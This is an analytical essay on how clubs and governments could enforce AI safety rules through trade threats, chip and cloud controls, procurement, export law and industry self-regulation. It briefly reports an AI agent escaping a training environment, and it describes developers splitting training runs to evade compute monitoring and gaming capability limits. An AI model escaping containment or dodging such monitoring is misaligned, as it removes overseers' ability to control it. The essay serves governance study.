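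A powerful outsider can also use trade threats against an agreement. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, were about to adopt a charge on emissions from ships. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Nobody knows how many votes the threats changed, but a safety club that tried to penalise the United States should expect a similar response.

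### What trade law allows

WTO members have promised not to discriminate against each other's goods. Article XX of their main agreement on trade in goods makes exceptions for measures that protect life or health, or that conserve natural resources that could run out. To use the conservation exception, a country must also restrict its own producers or consumers. Under either exception, it may not discriminate arbitrarily or use the environment as an excuse to protect its own industry.

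A dispute over shrimp and sea turtles clarified these conditions. Turtles drown in shrimp nets, so American law required shrimp boats to fit their nets with a hatch that lets turtles escape. The United States also banned shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles in the same way. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim of the ban but not the way the United States had applied it. American officials had insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same programme, whatever their local conditions. They had also negotiated seriously with some countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that protected turtles equally well, and it offered to negotiate with everyone. It kept the ban, and the judges upheld it in 2001 when Malaysia challenged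 it again.

A trade measure therefore stands a better chance if it judges results, lets countries choose how to achieve them and follows a serious attempt to negotiate. Mavroidis and Tarr designed their club with these conditions in mind. Members would commit to net-zero emissions but choose their own policies. They would charge outsiders a general tariff of up to 10 percent and higher tariffs on carbon-intensive goods. The general tariff seems the hardest part to defend, because it would apply to many goods that have little to do with emissions. Mavroidis and Tarr believe the WTO would accept their club, but they acknowledge that it raises unsettled questions. Nordhaus's version would need a change to WTO rules, and each of the two amendments WTO members have passed took about twenty years.

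Trade law is also less of an obstacle than it was. The WTO has had no working appeal court since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can usually block the ruling by appealing. This gives a safety club more freedom to penalise outsiders, but leaves its members less protected if outsiders retaliate.

### When a threat moved a powerful country

A dispute over steel shows that the threat of tariffs can change policy even in the United States. In 2002 the US put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state President George W. Bush needed to win in the next election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin.

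The threat had several advantages. Europe bought enough American goods to do real damage, and it chose goods whose producers had political influence. It could act at little cost to itself. The United States knew exactly how to end the dispute, and had to give up only a policy that helped one industry. Barrett points out that trade agreements are easier to enforce than climate agreements because trade is between pairs of countries, so the country that suffers from a violation can punish it directly. When a country damages the climate or neglects AI safety, the harm is spread across the world, and each victim would prefer that another country punish the offender.

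None of the environmental agreements clearly shows a major power accepting costly limits because of a trade threat. The Montreal Protocol seems to come closest, but the threat's effect is hard to measure because companies also expected to profit from substitutes. Suppose following the rules would cost a country 10, its companies expect to gain 12 from selling substitutes, and staying out would cost it 5 in lost trade. It would join even without the threat. If the expected gain were 7, it would join only because of the threat. An observer would see a country face a threat and join in both cases, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

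Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages the ozone layer, offers a rough comparison. The treaty that covered CFCs also covered methyl bromide and banned trade in it with non-members, but strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good substitute. Rich countries were due to stop using it in 2005, except for uses that members agreed were critical. The United States asked for large exemptions, and members allowed the country to use more than a third as much that year as it had in 1991. Ending most of this use took roughly another decade. The trade rules were much the same as for CFCs, so the poorer substitutes probably explain much of the delay.

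The Kigali Amendment, which members adopted in 2016, has the same difficulty as the original treaty. It limits HFCs, gases that replaced many CFCs but also warm the climate. Its ban on trade with outsiders does not begin until 2033, yet China and India joined in 2021, and the US Senate approved it in 2022. In the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, Barrett and colleagues credit the coming ban for these decisions, because it puts more pressure on outsiders as membership grows. But Rabe reports that American companies with patents on newer chemicals also saw an advantage in the treaty's mix of trade restrictions and subsidies.

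The Montreal trade ban also gave companies more reason to develop substitutes, because keeping out cheap CFCs from non-members made the market for substitutes larger and less risky. Dugoua argues that the resulting research lowered the expected cost of further cuts and helped governments agree to stricter limits. A company or country that supported the treaty because it expected to sell substitutes may therefore have been responding partly to the trade ban.

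## Which penalties could reach a frontier developer

A frontier developer with no use for a club's shared models still depends on customers abroad and on chips that only a few countries can make. It may also rent data centres from another company, and it often wants government contracts. Club members that control any of these could threaten to cut off the developer's access. The threat works if losing access would hurt the developer more than following the safety rules, and if the developer believes that the members would carry it out.

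### When exclusion costs more than compliance

Suppose, for illustration, that the club's rules would cost a developer 10 percent of its annual profit, and that customers in club countries supply 30 percent of that profit. The developer would lose that 30 percent by staying out, so it complies.

The developer may see only a chance *q* that the club will act, and it may expect to replace a share *r* of the lost profit by selling elsewhere. It then complies only if

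*q* × (1 − *r*) × 30 > 10

| Case | Expected loss from staying out | Cost of the rules | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The club is certain to act | 30 | 10 | Comply |
| There is a 50 percent chance that the club will act | 15 | 10 | Comply |
| The chance is 50 percent, and the developer could replace 40 percent of the lost profit | 9 | 10 | Stay out |
| The club is certain to act, but its rules delay the developer's best model | 30 | 40 | Stay out |

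Audits cost little compared with the revenue from a large foreign market, but a long delay to a company's best model might not. The threat of losing that market could therefore persuade a company to accept audits but not a pause.

The simple test can understate the penalty, because a developer's training costs don't fall when it loses customers. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and spends 60 on training and other fixed costs and 20 on serving its customers, which leaves a profit of 20. If it loses 30 percent of its customers, revenue falls to 70 and the cost of serving the rest is 14, which leaves a loss of 4. But when chips are scarce, the developer could use the chips that served the lost customers to serve customers elsewhere, and it would then lose much less.

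A club that included most of Europe might well account for 30 percent of a developer's sales. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 49 percent of its 2024 revenue in the United States and 29 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, though most of that revenue came from advertising. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of its Claude models was outside the United States, but most of its revenue comes from businesses, so the foreign share of its revenue could be quite different.

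Exclusion also hurts the club's members, who lose a product they want. Their loss depends on what they can use instead. In another invented example, the best model is worth 100 to a member country's businesses, a rival leader's model is worth 95, and the best open-weight model is worth 60. If the club excludes only the developer of the best model, the businesses lose 5. If all the leaders refuse the rules together, excluding them means a loss of 40, which makes the threat much less believable.

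A pool could help here even though no leader wants it. If the club's shared models were worth 70 to those businesses, excluding all the leaders would cost 30 instead of 40, so the club could hold out for longer, much as a strike fund lets workers do. I think this is a better argument for pooling models than the hope that a leader will join to use them, but it requires the shared models to be clearly better than the open-weight ones.

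### Closing a market

Italy has already used access to its customers as leverage against an AI developer. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Although Italy is a fairly small market, these changes were easy to make, so the case is weak evidence about what a country could get in return for access.

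The European Commission has stronger powers under the European Union's AI Act. It can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the company to withdraw the model from the European market. A developer that objected could pay the fine, leave Europe, or sell a different version there. Selling a different version would satisfy a rule about what a chatbot may tell its users, but not one about how the company trains its models, because the danger could arise before a model is sold.

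In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a way for many countries to use market access together. Governments would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards, check whether each country has adopted and enforced them, and certify countries rather than companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

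The plan borrows from shipping, aviation and banking. The International Maritime Organization audits countries but can't punish them itself. Ports punish them by detaining or turning away ships from a country with a bad audit. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments meet international safety standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its government doesn't.

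Any one country would be tempted to keep importing and leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying from uncertified countries would lose its own access to the other members' markets. Members would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, which is the reverse of most treaties. They might do so if the uncertified country were the United States, because most members would probably want an exemption, much like the separate agreements that let American companies keep trading hazardous waste outside the Basel Convention.

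The import ban is so broad that an exemption becomes more likely. It could cover most American software, as well as an American car if engineers had used an American model to design the brakes. Applied strictly, it would nearly end trade with the United States. A narrower ban covering only the models would cost members less and be easier to police, but it would not affect a developer's indirect sales.

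If the club certified countries, frontier developers would deal with their own national regulator, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn their secrets. Careful companies would also have a reason to lobby a reluctant government, because without certification they would lose foreign customers just as careless companies would. But if the government still refused, a careful company could do nothing to regain access. A club that certified companies directly could admit that company while excluding other leading developers. The excluded developers' customers could then switch to it, which would make exclusion easier for members to bear.

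Foreign aviation regulators have restricted the use of a leading American company's product. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second to crash in five months, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that, while the American regulator waited until 13 March. European officials later did their own review and let the aircraft fly again about two months after the Americans had.

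Boeing depended on foreign airlines as customers, and those airlines could lease other planes or buy from Airbus. The regulators also had two crashes as evidence. A safety club would want to act before a comparable disaster, based on test results that a developer could dispute.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Computing power is easy to track and to withhold. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* repeats a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), the most important companies in making advanced AI chips are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

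Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check whether each country regulates frontier AI properly, and members would not export large quantities of the best chips to countries that failed. The agreement would take shape in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity in a register of sales and transfers. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, would be enough to start it.
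2. Sellers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, which might confirm a chip's location or allow members to disable it remotely.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that don't follow the agency's rules.

Controls on advanced AI chips would leave nearly all electronics alone, because these chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced. Stockpiling would help buyers only briefly, since new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive. If a developer started with as much computing power as its rivals but could buy no more chips, and they doubled theirs every year, it would have half as much as they did after one year and a quarter after two. It would keep the chips it already owned, so the penalty would build slowly, while frontier AI advances within months.

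Other proposals are harsher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that violators could pay large fines, lose their export privileges and lose access to chip design software and updates. Losing updates would affect even the equipment that a company already has.

American sanctions on two Chinese companies give some idea of how such penalties work. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a telecoms manufacturer that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and software, so it halted its main operations within weeks. To end the ban, it paid a fine of $1 billion, set aside another $400 million, replaced its board and accepted American-appointed compliance monitors for ten years.

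Huawei, a much larger company than ZTE, responded to American restrictions by investing heavily in Chinese suppliers. The United States limited its supplies from 2019 and then blocked chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Huawei had more money than ZTE, strong government backing and no clear way to satisfy Washington, whereas ZTE had no alternative suppliers and knew what it had to do to end the ban.

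The United States imposed the penalty in both cases, and most of the chip proposals also assume it will be the enforcer. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for the United States to sell its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recounts. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped most countries' purchases of advanced AI chips and offered more to those that met security conditions. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still describes the rule as a sign that governments are willing to make access depend on verifiable compliance.

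A chip agreement of this kind would mainly restrain followers, because the strongest developers are in the country that would control the supply. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries that might resent it, and acknowledges that critics could call it as unfair as the nuclear treaty. Belfield's separate plan for domestic regulation would reach the strongest developers, because a government could require its own companies to accept oversight before accumulating large numbers of chips. The US government could do this without a club if it were willing.

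On paper, the other four suppliers have enormous power even without the United States. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, including those that Nvidia and Google design. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and these machines need regular servicing and spare parts. If Taiwan and the Netherlands both refused to supply American developers, that would put far more pressure on them than losing access to any shared pool of data.

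It is hard to imagine Taiwan or the Netherlands withholding chips or chipmaking machines from the United States. Taiwan depends on American arms and political support for its defence. ASML's machines contain American technology, and Washington has already used that dependence, along with diplomacy, to limit what the company sells to China. TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona, which a Taiwanese export ban would not cover. The suppliers' control over chips probably helps them more in shaping a club's rules than in penalizing the United States.

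### Cloud services

Many AI companies rent computing power instead of owning it, so the cloud companies that supply it could also enforce a club's rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four jobs for cloud companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records, checking customers' activity, and cutting off customers who break the rules. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long. It could probably distinguish a large training run from ordinary use without reading the customer's data, but it could not yet tell what data the customer was training on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test.

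A developer might try to hide a training run by splitting it among several suppliers. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult if regulators set their threshold just above the size of today's largest runs. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, so a developer would have to split the run among more than ten suppliers, and few companies could each supply that share. Better distributed training would make splitting easier, so this protection would not last forever.

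Cutting off cloud access is a poor way to punish a leading developer, however. Google develops models and owns its data centres. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a cloud company might lose money by reporting its best customer. Heim and colleagues recognise that such partners have an unusually strong incentive to collude, and suggest outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers. They also consider rules to make cloud companies more independent of their customers.

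The largest cloud companies are American too, so other governments have power only over the data centres on their own soil. They could order those data centres to stop serving a developer, but the developer could move much of the work elsewhere. Even the United States lacked full authority when Heim and colleagues wrote. It could restrict foreign customers with a record of using American clouds for cyberattacks, but no law clearly let it stop a foreign company from training a model that might prove dangerous. It had even less power over domestic training. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order they had based their case study on.

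For countries that rent rather than supply, Heim and colleagues suggest a system modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering. If a country falls short of those standards, foreign banks may treat its transactions with suspicion. A country's access to advanced chips could similarly depend on how well it supervises its cloud companies. Heim and colleagues warn that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead. Some governments might also offer light rules to attract business, as Ireland did with low taxes.

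Heim and Trager worked on both this proposal and the certification plan, so the two are not independent. Both are also easiest to apply to a country that needs something from the United States.

### Government contracts

A government can refuse to buy from a developer without passing a law that binds anyone else. Public authorities in the European Union spend about 14 percent of the bloc's economic output on goods and services, so a joint rule that hospitals, schools and ministries may use only certified models could affect a lot of sales. The simplest response for the developer would be to concentrate on private customers.

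Direct government contracts have been small for the leading developers. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For OpenAI, that was at most about 1.5 percent of its roughly $13 billion in revenue that year.

A government can make the penalty much larger by extending it to government contractors. A 2018 American law barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment and from doing business with contractors that used it. A similar rule for AI could force banks, engineering firms and aircraft makers to choose between a developer's models and their public contracts. It would harm many companies that had done nothing wrong, so a club would probably have to reserve it for serious violations. Club members would again need a good alternative model for their contractors to use.

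### What the home government can do

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could reach a frontier developer faster than any foreign market could. A Commerce Department export-control order made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October Lawfare analysis, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

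An executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products has good reason to volunteer. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, other countries would struggle to judge whether American testing met a club's standards.

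If the US government joined a club, it could enforce the club's rules by refusing export permission for any model that had not passed the agreed tests. Each leading developer would then risk losing its entire foreign market, a far stronger penalty than expulsion from the pool of shared models and data. None could escape the penalty by appealing to its own government.

Washington could also use export law to keep companies out of a club. Suppose a club required foreign experts to examine a model before release. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if it happens in California. If the Commerce Department refused permission, the company would almost certainly break the club's rule rather than the law. Signing up would therefore do little to bind a company unless its government at least tolerated the arrangement.

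Other countries could try to change the US government's mind by threatening American technology companies' foreign sales. Together these countries buy a great deal from those companies, and executives who feared losing the sales would lobby Washington. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds a gentler argument, that companies tend to favour common standards once national rules diverge too far, so a club could offer them one set of tests in place of many. I think this is the most promising use of foreign markets, at least for tests and audits, because compliance would also save developers money.

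The United States could answer a threat with tariffs or by cutting off chips and AI models. Retaliation made small climate clubs unstable in modeling studies, and a club of AI followers would be in a worse position because its members buy much of their technology from the country they would be threatening. Members could reduce the risk by making narrow demands and stating exactly how a developer could regain access. They would also do better to wait until they had a good alternative supplier. Without one, they could probably win better audits and incident reports but not a limit on what the leading developers build.

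### Compulsory membership at home

A willing home government can make joining a condition of doing business. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that Congress do this through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes binding rules under government supervision. The proposal is modelled on FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A brokerage must belong to FINRA to trade securities with the public. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it from the business, and the firm can appeal to the government's securities regulator and then to the courts.

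Under the proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join an industry body. That body would be the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers already use to exchange safety information. Each company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, while larger ones would need public comment and the agency's approval within months.

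In Thomas's example, a new model scores above a set level on a test of biological danger. The developer would have to run further tests and reduce the danger before release. If the developer released the model without doing so, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the body failed to act, the agency could sue.

Compulsory rules set by law would address the leaders' main worry about restraint, which is that rivals will overtake them, because every American developer would face the same delay. Thomas reports that Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models because competitors had not made similar commitments. The law would also protect the companies from antitrust claims when they agreed on standards.

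FINRA's power comes from a law that makes firms join. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly planning would lack such a law, so a company that disliked its decision could resign and keep selling its models.

FINRA has a mixed record. Its examiners missed Bernie Madoff's fraud even though they supervised his firm, and critics say it is too secretive. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas argues that so few companies would be easier for the agency to watch, and that start-ups would have less to fear from burdensome rules because frontier models already cost billions of dollars. He may be right, but so few companies could also agree more easily on rules that suited them all, so a determined agency would matter more than the design of the board.

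Congress would have to pass the law, and Thomas sees a possible bargain between AI companies, who want federal rules that override state rules, and safety campaigners, who want rules with penalties. The law would still bind only companies that operate in the United States, so a Chinese developer could ignore it unless it wanted American customers. Congress might also keep the rules light for fear of falling behind China, though an international agreement could ease that fear.

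### Limits that the leaders propose for one another

While governments consider such laws, the leading developers have begun to discuss limits among themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) explains that developers would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

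OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word, or fragment of a word, a probability of *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. Averaging over a long text gives the model's loss, and

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a set value until they met the safety conditions. They would all have to test on the same text and count words the same way, or their figures would not be comparable.

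In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, publishing its own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan sees three problems with using loss as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code. A company could stop just short of the limit in the earlier stage, then use reinforcement learning to make its model far more capable.

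The two companies agree more about the need for limits than about how to define them, and neither has settled how to enforce them. Kaplan says companies could adopt the idea individually. Constantin notes that OpenAI's text doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The main penalty for a company that passed a limit early would presumably be that its rivals could do the same, and it would lose whatever safety and relief from competition their restraint had provided. That could be enough to restrain companies that are closely matched and can see what the others are doing. It would do little to restrain a company that expected a short burst of secret progress to put it permanently ahead, or one that had never adopted the limits.

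OpenAI says that in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models on its own, "at a real competitive cost". The pause suggests that a leading developer will sometimes hold back without a threat from anyone. But OpenAI was responding to an alarming event inside the company, which is different from obeying a limit that others set in advance.

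Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of its research done by AI and how it allocates its computing power. If every leading developer did this, a secret breach would be much harder. The evaluators could expose a company's breach but would have no power to stop it.

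OpenAI also seems to want governments involved. Its leaders have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder. Such a body would need a penalty, and the quickest one for American companies is still US export controls.

Under these proposals, the companies share measurements rather than models, data or computing power, and even that has a drawback. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing the company's perplexity figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki thought the need for common safety measures outweighed that concern, and Anthropic published its own figures within weeks. Each company's figures are more useful when it can compare them with a rival's, so leaders have reason to contribute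 to this small pool. But a company that refused to publish could still read everyone else's figures, so the pool offers no way to punish it.
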